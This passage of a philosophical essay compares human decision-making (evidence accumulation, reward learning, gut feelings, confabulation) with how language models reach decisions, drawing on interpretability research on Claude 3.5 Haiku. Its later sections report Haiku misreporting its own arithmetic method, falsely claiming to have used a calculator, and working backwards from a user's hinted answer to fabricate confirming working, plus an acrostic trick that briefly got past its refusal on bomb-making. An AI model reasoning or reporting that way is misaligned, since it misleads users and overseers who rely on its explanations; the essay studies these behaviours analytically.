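In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin defended considering where behaviour comes from when judging intelligence. When we credit another person with intelligence, he says, we rely on their behaviour and on our knowledge that a human with a normal brain produced it, without a phone to cheat with. We start from our own case and credit others with intelligence when we have good reason to think that they are doing something appropriately similar. If we leave out information about origins to avoid bias when we judge a machine, he argues, we ignore relevant evidence.

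He compares this to recognising fruit. A quick look is enough in a grocer's shop, but not if we know that people have been making objects that look like fruit. With some invented numbers, suppose that a wax pear looks exactly like a real one. In a shop where one pear in a thousand is wax, a customer who trusts her eyes will be right 999 times out of 1,000. In a theatre's props room where nine pears in ten are wax, a pear with the same appearance has only a one in ten chance of being real. In general,

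odds after looking = odds before looking × (chance of this look if real ÷ chance of this look if wax),

and because the fraction is 1 here, the look leaves the odds where the location put them.

Maudlin is right to consider a system's origin when judging whether it reasons. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they would produce human-sounding conversation whether or not they reasoned. Their fluency is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than a stranger's would be, just as a correct exam answer is weaker evidence of understanding if the candidate had already seen the paper. But further tests can outweigh origin. A customer who finds a pear in a props room can cut it open, and after that it hardly matters where she found it. Similarly, an examiner can set new questions, and a language model can be tested on problems that no one had solved when it was trained.

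Maudlin treats a system's origin as evidence of how it works. He would find the inference much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. His view therefore doesn't support the second half of premise 4, which says that biology itself matters.

Another commenter asked Maudlin whether he would ever call a machine intelligent because of its output alone, if it performed well enough by methods very unlike ours. He said no, because of the lookup table. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being larger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. The lookup table shows that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't settle how probable good output makes intelligence in a machine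 far too small to hold the table.

Maudlin's standard is whether a machine does something appropriately similar to what we do, but he acknowledges that we don't understand how we do it. Until we know more, we can't tell whether a machine's departures from human processing resemble the Martians' or the lookup table's.

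## How human beings reach decisions

Maudlin wants to compare machines with human beings, so we need an account of how human beings reach decisions. Neuroscientists have a partial one, which we can use to examine premise 1, that human beings reach decisions by biological decision processes. Nobody disputes this premise if it means only that neurons carry out the processes, but premise 4 requires the biology itself to matter. So for each mechanism researchers have described, we can ask whether it depends on living tissue or is a computation that happens to run there.

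### Adding up evidence

In a common laboratory task, a person or a monkey watches a cloud of dots on a screen. Most of the dots move at random, but some drift together to the left or right, and the viewer has to report which way. The neurons that respond to motion fire so irregularly that their activity at any one instant doesn't reliably indicate the direction. A brain that pools their signals over time will judge the direction more accurately, but it needs a rule for when to stop.

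Statisticians worked on the same problem during the Second World War. Suppose an inspector has an urn of red and blue balls and knows that 60 per cent are one colour, but not which. She draws one ball at a time and puts it back. A red ball is 1.5 times as likely to come from a mostly red urn as from a mostly blue one, so each red ball multiplies the odds that the urn is mostly red by 1.5, and each blue ball divides them by 1.5. If she starts with even odds and stops when one colour is five ahead, the odds in favour of that colour are 1.5^5, or about 7.6 to 1. She will be right about 88 per cent of the time, after 19 draws on average. No other method with the same error rate needs fewer draws on average.

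The *drift-diffusion model* is a continuous version of this rule. A running total *x* starts at zero and changes in each brief moment by a steady amount plus a random one:

d*x* = *v* d*t* + *s* d*W*

The drift *v* is the average rate at which evidence for the right answer comes in, *s* is the size of the noise, and d*W* is a random nudge that is as likely to be up as down. The decision ends when *x* reaches a boundary at +*a*, which gives the right answer, or at −*a*, which gives the wrong one. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the two results that matter most:

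chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*/*s*²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in the brackets grows. With *v* = *s* = 1, only the boundary is left to choose. The last two columns of the table below give the number of correct answers per unit of time if a fixed pause separates decisions.

| Boundary *a* | Correct | Mean time | Correct per unit of time, pause of 1 | Correct per unit of time, pause of 5 |
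|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.153 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.142 |

A wider boundary makes decisions more accurate but slower, and each further gain in accuracy takes more time. The first 15 percentage points take about half a unit of time, and the next ten take more than twice as long. Whether the extra accuracy is worthwhile depends on the wait before the next decision. When the wait is short, hasty answers produce the most correct responses over time, but when it is long, the middle boundary does better than either of the others.

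The model fits people's behaviour in such tasks well. For instance, it reproduces the distribution of response times, which cluster at the fast end with a long tail of slow ones. Neurons in a region of the monkey's parietal cortex that helps control eye movements also behave roughly as the model predicts. Their firing rate, averaged over many trials, climbs faster when the motion is stronger. But the average can mislead, because firing that jumped suddenly at a different moment on each trial would also average out to a smooth climb.

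Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 neurons at once while two monkeys made nearly 18,000 decisions about moving dots. Recording that many neurons let them follow a single decision. The combined signal wandered up and down, and signals from different trials spread apart over time much as the model predicts. In decisions that took at least 0.67 seconds, the signal's level at 0.55 seconds helped to predict both what the monkey would choose and when. That level also accounted for much of what earlier levels had predicted, as expected if the signal is a running total that already includes them.

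These are correlations, so they do not prove that this group of neurons makes the choice. Work on mice suggests that many brain areas contribute to a choice. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, found small groups of neurons accumulating evidence in most of the brain areas they recorded. Twelve laboratories pooled recordings from 621,733 neurons in 139 mice for *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* and found ramping activity that correlated with the choice in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, far from the cortex.

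The rule itself does not require a brain. Bogacz and his colleagues illustrated it by running the middle row of the table 100,000 times on a computer. They also compared six models of how such decisions might work, some of them based on particular arrangements of neurons. In one arrangement, two groups of neurons inhibit each other. In another, the inputs to each group inhibit the other group directly. All but one of the models were versions of drift-diffusion, at least with suitable settings, so different neural circuits can carry out the same computation, which is an example of multiple realization within neuroscience.

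A loan officer's decision is harder to fit into the model. In the dots task, people choose between two fixed answers in about a second, whereas the officer first has to work out which facts in the file count as evidence and how strongly. The model takes as given both the drift and the value of a correct answer, which determines where the boundary should go.

### Learning from reward

An animal can learn what things are worth by comparing what it gets with what it expected. Let *V* be the total future reward that an animal or program expects from its present situation, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When a reward *r* arrives, the *prediction error* is

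*r* + γ*V*(next state) − *V*(present state).

If the result is positive, things have gone better than expected and the old estimate should go up. If it is negative, the estimate should come down.

Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a drink of juice worth 1, and γ is 1. The first time, the learner doesn't yet associate the light with juice, so *V*(light) is 0 and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the learner corrects its estimate by half of each error, *V*(light) rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and eventually gets very close to 1. The juice now produces almost no error, because the learner expects it once the light comes on. The learner can't predict the light itself, so the error when it comes on is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

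*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compares this arithmetic with recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which release a chemical messenger long associated with reward. Before training, most of these neurons fired a burst when the monkey received juice. After several days in which a light signalled that the monkey could touch a lever for juice, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light. The responses to unexpected, expected and missing juice match the errors of 1, 0 and −1 respectively.

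The same rule explains an odd result in rats. Once rats have learned that a light predicts food, they learn nothing about a sound that an experimenter later adds to the light. The light already predicts the food fully, so there is no error to learn from.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced the rule in the early 1980s, inspired by data on animal learning. Engineers used it to train machines before neuroscientists noticed how well it matched dopamine activity. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* therefore treats these principles of learning as general, applying to both biological and artificial learners.

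Whether dopamine really carries this error is again in dispute. *Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* calls the link one of the great triumphs of computational neuroscience, but also describes the account as under increasing strain from effects that it did not predict. A rival theory, set out in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, has animals look backwards. When a reward arrives, they learn how often the cue came before it, and then convert that into a forecast by Bayes' rule:

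*p*(reward | cue) = *p*(cue | reward) × *p*(reward) / *p*(cue)

If a light comes before 90 per cent of rewards, but lights are three times as common as rewards, the forecast chance of a reward after a light is 0.9 × 1/3, or 30 per cent. The theory implies that animals should learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, and the experimenters found that they do. Supporters of the two accounts still disagree about which experiments distinguish between them. The outcome makes little difference to premise 4, because a computer can run either equation.

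The case for a biological difference is stronger for *r*, the reward term in the formula. Schultz and his colleagues point out that an animal values the same thing differently depending on its internal state, so juice is worth more to a thirsty monkey. In an engineered system, the designers' goals determine what counts as a reward. An animal and a machine may update their estimates in the same way but differ in what determines their rewards.

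### Gut feelings and the Iowa gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis* gives the body a larger part in decisions. It says that past outcomes leave emotional reactions attached to the options we consider. When we think of an option again, the reaction returns as a bodily state, or as the brain's representation of one, and steers us towards or away from that option. We may notice this as a gut feeling, but Damasio holds that it can also happen without our awareness.

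The best-known evidence comes from a card game called the Iowa gambling task. Players choose 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how many cards they will draw or how the decks differ. Every card wins $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry losses. On average, ten cards from a $100 deck win $1,000 and lose $1,250, a net loss of $25 a card. Ten cards from a $50 deck win $500 and lose $250, a net gain of $25 a card.

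In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) stopped the game after 20 cards and then every ten cards to ask players what they knew and felt about it. They also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. Healthy players sweated more before they took a card from a bad deck, and they seemed to start avoiding those decks before they could say why. On average they voiced a hunch at around card 50. Those who could eventually explain the game did so at around card 80, and 30 per cent never could. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, didn't develop this early sweating. They kept choosing from the bad decks, though some could say which were bad.

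If this is right, bodily signals can guide a person before conscious knowledge does. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than they had said. Bechara and his colleagues had asked open questions, such as what the player knew about what was going on, and people often leave things they are unsure of out of their answers to such questions. Maia and McClelland had 20 students rate each deck and estimate its winnings, its average loss and the number of losses in ten cards. They could then calculate what each student should expect from a deck. A student who said that a deck paid $100 a card and took back $1,250 once in ten cards should expect to lose an average of $25 a card (100 − 1,250/10 = −25).

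Whenever Maia and McClelland asked, most players knew enough to prefer one of the decks with the best results so far, and their answers showed this more reliably than their choices did. Another 20 students answered the original open questions and again seemed to know much less. The order of the cards also matters. One of the $100 decks gives nine wins in a row before its first loss, of $1,250, so a player who likes that deck early is reading the evidence correctly.

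Maia and McClelland acknowledged that players who can report something useful when asked may not have used it when they chose. But if the players had the knowledge, no unconscious bodily signal is needed to explain why they chose well.

Another possible explanation for the sweating is that the bad decks in the original game were also more variable. When Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks varied more, players sweated more before choosing from the good decks, and kept choosing them. When Fellows and Farah shuffled the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, patients with the same kind of brain damage as the original patients did about as well as healthy players. Such patients may have trouble giving up a choice that was rewarded earlier.

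Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that Maia and McClelland had repeated only part of the experiment, with no patients and no measure of skin conductance. *Emotion-based learning*, a review of research on the game, adds that questions about numbers measure explicit knowledge and can miss feelings that also help a player choose. Both points are fair, but neither shows that feeling guides the choice before the player has that knowledge, as originally claimed.

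Later results have been weak or mixed. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory skin conductance and success in the game, which means that sweating is associated with roughly 5 per cent of the variation in how well people play. Few of those studies reported following standard procedures. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, players improved once they had the relevant knowledge, and differences in bodily response between the decks did not explain the improvement. In the first of two studies in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, losses produced more sweating than gains, but not after the researchers allowed for how far the game had gone. In the second, gains produced more sweating than losses.

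Emotion probably contributes to many decisions, and the hypothesis is consistent with thinking contributing too. But the evidence from this game is too weak to show that bodily reactions guide choices before thinking does. Even if they do, a marker that makes an option more or less attractive based on its past outcomes does the same job as *V* in the learning rule. Damasio also allows the brain's representation of a bodily state to stand in for the state itself. If a program stored a warning against a certain kind of loan, the warning would play the same causal role without any bodily reaction.

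### Sensing and needing

Feeling the stomach tighten is an example of *interoception*, the sensing of the body's internal state. Nerves and chemical signals carry information to the brain about heartbeat, breathing, temperature, and levels of water and sugar in the blood. The brain uses this information to keep these within the range the body can survive. Some of the information reaches awareness as thirst, breathlessness or unease, but much of it never does.

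A small model shows how this could supply the missing *r*. Suppose *d* is the body's water shortage, discomfort is *d*², and the reward from a drink is the discomfort it removes. For someone 4 units short, a drink of 1 unit reduces discomfort from 16 to 9, so its reward is 7. For someone 1 unit short, the same drink reduces discomfort from 1 to 0, so its reward is 1. For someone who needs no water, its reward is −1, because it takes the body past the right level. The reward from a drink of a given size therefore depends only on the drinker's state.

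But this is also an equation, and an engineer could use it in a robot by letting *d* stand for missing battery charge. The robot would sense its own state, act to correct it and assign more value to the charger as the battery ran down. So if regulation is what matters, machines lack it only when their designers leave it out. A defender of the biological argument has to claim that living things have something more than this regulation.

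The best candidate for a difference in kind is what happens when regulation fails. A person deprived of oxygen for several minutes dies, along with the brain that was doing the regulating. A robot with a flat battery can usually restart a week later where it stopped. Failure affects the loan program even less. If someone reversed the sign of its reward, so that it favoured borrowers likely to default, it would run just as smoothly. A body that treated thirst as a reward would soon die, so living things are limited in what they can value in a way that programs are not.

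This difference is real and hard to reproduce on ordinary computers, but it is less clear how it bears on a particular decision. Whether the woman gets her 20,000 doesn't affect the officer's blood sugar. It may affect the officer's standing with her manager, and so her salary and eventually her meals, but the connection is so indirect that the need to stay alive explains little about why she refused this applicant and accepted the next. People also make decisions that go against their bodily needs, as hunger strikers do. Someone may still hold that no system could care about anything without the need to stay alive, or that intelligence requires a living body, but both claims need separate arguments.

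The officer's unease about the file is a more direct way her body could affect the decision. If the unease made her reread the file and notice the missed payments, it changed the result. She would probably say it did, but she could be wrong. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how accurately people explain their own decisions.

### What people know about their own decisions

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. Maia and McClelland, who are sceptical about unconscious signals in the card game, accept that people sometimes explain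 their choices without mentioning what seems to have caused them. Psychologists call a sincere but false account *confabulation*.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people photographs of two faces, asked which was more attractive, and then handed them the chosen photograph so that they could explain their choice. On some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to pass over the other photograph instead. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that participants pointed out the swap in only 13 per cent of these trials. In most of the others, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Researchers have since obtained similar results with tastes, smells, sounds and people's answers to moral questions.

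A person who says she chose a face for its smile, when she had rejected that face, can't be reporting what caused her choice. She may have made up a reason by looking at the picture in her hand, though she might have remembered the real one if the photographs had not been swapped. Her listener, and apparently she herself, would have trouble telling an invented reason from a remembered one.

The share of people who miss the swap depends on how the experimenter counts. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes an experiment in Singapore with 32 participants and five swaps for each. The participants reported 27 of the 160 swaps straight away, or 16.9 per cent, which is close to the original figure. When the researchers asked at the end whether anything had gone wrong, another 12 people mentioned the swaps, which raised the share of participants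 who had noticed at least one from 37.5 to 75 per cent.

The detections were also unevenly spread across participants. If every swap had the same independent 16.9 per cent chance of detection, about 60 per cent of participants would have immediately reported at least one of their five. Only 37.5 per cent did, so a minority must have caught several swaps each while most caught none.

In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants detected 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces but only 18 per cent between sad ones. Children who chose between toys noticed at least half of the swaps immediately, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence, partly from pupil size, that some participants register a swap without mentioning it. Politeness or doubt may keep them quiet.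 The 13 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people know what they chose, and it comes from choices that mattered little to them.

A sincere explanation of a decision is weaker evidence of how it was made than it seems. This is true of a loan officer's explanation and, for other reasons, of a language model's. The officer may say she was worried that an applicant had been in the job for eight months, when her decision depended mostly on the applicant's resemblance to an earlier borrower. Her manager could check by changing only the time in the job in some of her old files and mixing them with new ones to see whether her decisions changed. He could test a language model in the same way.

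## How language models reach decisions, compared with people

Changing one line in a loan file shows only how a language model's output responds. Researchers can also examine the steps between input and output, because they can read and alter every number the network computes. They can therefore test premise 2, that machines lack biological decision processes, at each of Marr's three levels. The premise is plainly true at the level of implementation, since chips are not neurons. If models nevertheless followed the same steps as people, for the same ends, the premise would establish only a difference in material.

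### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Most people learn to do this sum from right to left. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5 to get 9.

Haiku instead uses one path through the network to estimate the rough size of the answer, about 92, and another to work out only the last digit. The second path responds to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and looks up the last digit of their sum, which is 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so a rough estimate picks out the right one whenever it is off by less than 5, and here it was off by 3.

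When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But they found that it had used the same two paths in that conversation. Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation didn't match the calculation because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. The two paths developed because they produced correct sums, while the model learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and nothing in that training forces the explanation to match the calculation.

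Haiku and a schoolchild add numbers using different algorithms, although both have memorised the sums of single digits. The difference has little to do with biology, because a person with a pencil could estimate the size of the answer and then work out the last digit, and an ordinary calculator carries digits much as the child does. The difference is like that between human beings and Block's Martians, who reach the same conclusions by another sound method.

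The lookup step also operates in texts that aren't written as arithmetic. In a list of scientific references, Haiku had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the model again needed the last digit of 6 + 9. When the researchers replaced that step with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Haiku reuses one small table in every context that requires it, while Block's lookup machine would need a separate entry for each such text.

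### How the tracing works

A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so its value reveals little about what the network is doing. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the parts of Haiku that process one token at a time. Its 30 million units are called *features*. Only a few are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as the state of Texas or numbers that end in 6. For a given text, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the output. They then drop the weak links, group features with related meanings, and draw what remains as a diagram.

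For example, Haiku completes the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. The diagram describes the imitation, so the researchers also altered Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". That would be hard to explain if Haiku had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. The diagram also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut ran alongside the two-step inference.

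The method's imitation of Haiku is imperfect, so the diagrams include unlabelled blocks for whatever it fails to reproduce. The method also doesn't explain what causes attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another, because the researchers copy Haiku's attention patterns and treat them as given. They estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even there, they say, they captured only a small fraction of what was going on. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says the company doesn't understand how its models do most of the things they do.

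The method is therefore better at showing that a mechanism exists than that one is absent. If an alteration changes the output as predicted, the researchers have probably found a real mechanism, but Haiku may also have done calculations that the imitation missed and the diagram therefore omits. Haiku also dates from October 2024, so larger models of 2026 may well add numbers differently.

### When the stated reasoning is false

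The working that a model writes out before it answers is sometimes an accurate guide to how it reached its decision. In one problem, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64 and wrote that it would take the square root of 64. The diagram of the network's computation showed it computing that root. The prompt also contained a suggested answer, but when the researchers changed the suggestion, Haiku still got 8 for the root and the right final result.

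Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers found no trace of a calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing.

The researchers then gave Haiku the same problem and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The problem required Haiku to find a cosine and multiply it by 5. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the diagram showed that the network had got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Read in order, the working seems to confirm the user's answer, because 5 × 0.8 = 4. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Haiku's working ended with that one instead.

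A bank could run into the same problem if an officer notes in a file that she is inclined to refuse the application. A model may work backwards from her note and produce reasons that read like an independent assessment. People also sincerely give reasons that did not produce their choices, as in the experiment with the swapped photographs, so the bank could not safely rely on an officer's explanation either. In both cases, the bank can learn more by removing the hint and asking again.

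### Rating news sources

One claim in the *Nature* exchange was that models match people's judgments of news sources but rely on different criteria. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) examined both parts of that claim in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, but used different groups of people for each.

In one study, six models rated 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their home pages. The models were GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick. The study used ratings from NewsGuard, whose trained staff assess sites by written rules, as the standard. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the sites it considered unreliable. They did worse on the sites it considered reliable, of which GPT-4o mini rated 32 per cent unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent. All six were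 more likely to reject a reliable site if it leaned to the political right.

The researchers compared the criteria people used to judge 27 Italian sites with those used by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model put through the same procedure. They brought 50 people with no training in assessing news into a laboratory in Rome. Each person chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at a home page and up to two articles, scored the site on each criterion and gave a verdict. Gemini did these steps in separate runs, with one to choose the criteria, others to fetch pages, one for each score and a last one for the verdict.

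Gemini and the participants both put factual accuracy first. Gemini also consistently ranked ownership transparency (whether a site declares who owns and funds it) among its top three criteria. The participants rarely chose it and often placed it last. They gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

Gemini and the participants also reached different verdicts. Gemini rejected every site that NewsGuard rated unreliable, but it also rejected 77 per cent of the sites that the participants considered reliable. The participants' verdicts bore no clear relation to NewsGuard's. So the models' verdicts resembled those of experts, and one model used different criteria from untrained people. This does not show that models and people reach the same verdicts by different criteria, because the people whose criteria the researchers recorded reached different verdicts. Loru and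 colleagues note that professional fact-checkers look into who owns a site, so on that point Gemini's criteria were closer to an expert's than the participants' were. An experienced fact-checker and a trainee might differ in much the same way.

A list of criteria is also a poor guide to how anyone reached a verdict. The shoppers who chose between identical stockings would no doubt have listed sensible criteria. Gemini chose its criteria before it received any pages, so its list shows what the model writes when someone asks how to judge news. Loru and colleagues suggest that people who put accuracy first were probably deliberating, while a model that does so relies on word associations from its training, but their experiment did not measure either process.

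A simpler test gave more direct evidence of how the models decide. The researchers gave them only a site's web address, with no text from the page, and scored the results with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model flags the wrong sites or misses the right ones. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. Because removing the text made so little difference, the models were probably relying on what they had learned in training about each site's reputation. A well-read person can do that too, but someone who has never heard of a site has to read it. Researchers could test whether a model relies more on reputation or text by putting an unreliable site's text under a trusted name and seeing whether the model rates it as reliable.

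### Seven fault lines

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) divides human judgment into seven stages, compares each with a stage of a language model's processing, and calls the gaps between them "fault lines".

| Fault line | People | Language models, on their account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from the senses and social contact | Start from text |
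| Parsing | Pick out objects, people and intentions | Cut text into tokens |
| Experience | Draw on remembered events, early intuitions about objects and minds, and learned concepts | Draw on statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals that direct their thinking | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would happen if things were different | Rely on correlations |
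| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgment | Have no such monitoring and always produce an answer |
| Value | Commit themselves, and bear the consequences of being wrong | Produce probable text with nothing at stake |

These claims belong to different levels of Marr's scheme. Motivation and value concern what a judgment is for, which is part of the top level. Parsing, causality and metacognition concern the steps that produce the judgment. None of the seven claims is about neurons as a material, so even if all of them are true, they support premise 4 only on the view that biology matters for the steps and aims it supplies.

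Quattrociocchi and his co-authors base their account on text generation as a random walk, in which the model moves from token to token according to learned probabilities and what looks like a conclusion is only the end of the path. But an observer could describe a novelist the same way, by assigning a probability to each next word given the words so far. The description leaves out whatever produces the probabilities, which is where any reasoning would take place.

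A language model that outputs one word at a time can still prepare for a word that comes several words later. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a line of verse that ended in "grab it" and asked for a second line to rhyme. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku had written any of the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

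In one test, a user gave Haiku four words and asked it to join their first letters and explain how to make the result. The letters spelled "bomb". Haiku refuses when asked directly how to make a bomb, but here it wrote out the word, began to explain, and refused only at the start of its next sentence. According to a diagram of the network's computation, separate paths supplied the letters, and nothing in the network represented the whole word until Haiku had written it. A person spelling out the same word would normally recognise it by the last letter. Here the difference in process also changed behaviour, in a way few people would have predicted from Haiku's ordinary refusals.

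### Causes and hypotheses

Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that a language model doesn't generate causal hypotheses, choose between competing interpretations or construct a causal model of the world. In a relevant medical example, Haiku was given the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked which one further symptom a doctor should ask about, Haiku answered visual disturbances.

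The prompt did not name any disease, but features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, and for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts were active inside the network. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of bile disorders. The network had represented two possible explanations of the symptoms, and the more active one determined its question, which is at least a simple way of choosing between hypotheses.

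Haiku could produce this question without a causal model, however, because a table pairing diseases with symptoms would be enough, even if it contained nothing about how a disease causes its symptoms. A causal model supports conclusions about interventions. Someone with a causal model of pre-eclampsia can work out that a drug to lower blood pressure will leave the underlying disease in place, although normal blood pressure and good health usually go together. The diagram doesn't show whether Haiku could work this out or would need to have read it.

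Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that models have no causal reasoning, citing experiments in which models did much worse when the causal relations were hypothetical or unfamiliar. These results suggest that the models relied on familiar associations. But a system with no causal reasoning at all should do no better than guessing, and people also find unfamiliar problems harder. Kirgis and colleagues' 2026 trial, in which agents did all the engineering, is also some evidence against the claim, because writing and repairing software involves predicting what will happen if a line changes. The trial doesn't show how the agents made such predictions, so it is still unclear whether they used anything like a causal model.

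### Knowing what one does not know

The claim about metacognition is easier to test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that language models "lack metacognition entirely" and that when a model outputs "I'm not sure", the phrase doesn't reflect any internal signal of confidence. An article in Scientific American similarly claims that a model cannot know when it is hallucinating (presenting false information as fact).

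Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, having picked a name the model would not recognise. Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. Asked about Michael Jordan, it answered basketball. A group of "can't answer" features inside the network appears to be active by default whenever a user asks something. When a name is familiar, features that stand for a known answer suppress the "can't answer" features.

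The researchers then switched on the known-answer features, and Haiku named an apparently random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features, it sometimes answered the question about Jordan with words such as "Underspecified". So Haiku's admission of ignorance depended on an internal signal. A language model has to output some token, but that token can begin an apology, just as a witness who has to answer can say that she doesn't know.

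The signal is crude. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and Haiku refused to answer when the researchers suppressed those features enough. Lindsey and colleagues cannot tell whether the mechanism depends on what information the model has or only on how familiar a name is. They also had to make changes much larger than the network's normal activity, and some changes did not have the expected effect, so they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

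Haiku therefore has a little of the metacognition that Quattrociocchi and his co-authors say models lack entirely. By Adler's definition, even a small amount of a property makes the difference one of degree rather than kind. The defender could reply that human metacognition includes more than a sense of whether an answer is available. People can notice a mistake halfway through a calculation, or decide that the stakes are too high for a guess. But these abilities also come in degrees, and the tests on Haiku do not show whether it lacks them.

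Haiku had some ability to tell whether it knew an answer, but its account of carrying the 1 shows that it could not reliably tell how it had reached one. The shoppers were similarly unaware of why they had chosen their stockings.

### A person and a component

In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) think the comparison behind the seven fault lines is badly set up. It compares a whole person, with a body, a history, colleagues and institutions, with a language model without the instructions, search tools, users and organisations that surround it in practice. They argue that the analysis therefore partly builds in the contrast it reports. They do accept that epistemia, Quattrociocchi and colleagues' term for a condition in which plausible wording takes the place of checking, is a real danger.

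They also think the comparison overrates human reasoning. People often reason from correlations, misjudge how sure they should be and fail to suspend judgment when the evidence is weak. Much of the reliability of human knowledge comes from written records, repeated experiments, hostile reviewers and other practices that catch individual errors. They say it is unfair to credit a person with these corrections while judging a model by its internal workings alone.

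Cabitza and Colombo doubt that the stages even correspond. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors compare cutting text into tokens with a person's perception of a situation. Cabitza and Colombo say this is like comparing the movement of a pen with the interpretation of the legal argument someone wrote with it. Both may be necessary, but one isn't a poor version of the other.

For a fairer comparison in the loan example, we could compare the officer working alone from memory with a model that has no tools. Or we could compare the bank's whole lending department, including its rules, its records and the manager who reviews refusals, with a department that uses a model and keeps the same safeguards. Quattrociocchi and colleagues come close to comparing the whole department with a model that has no tools.

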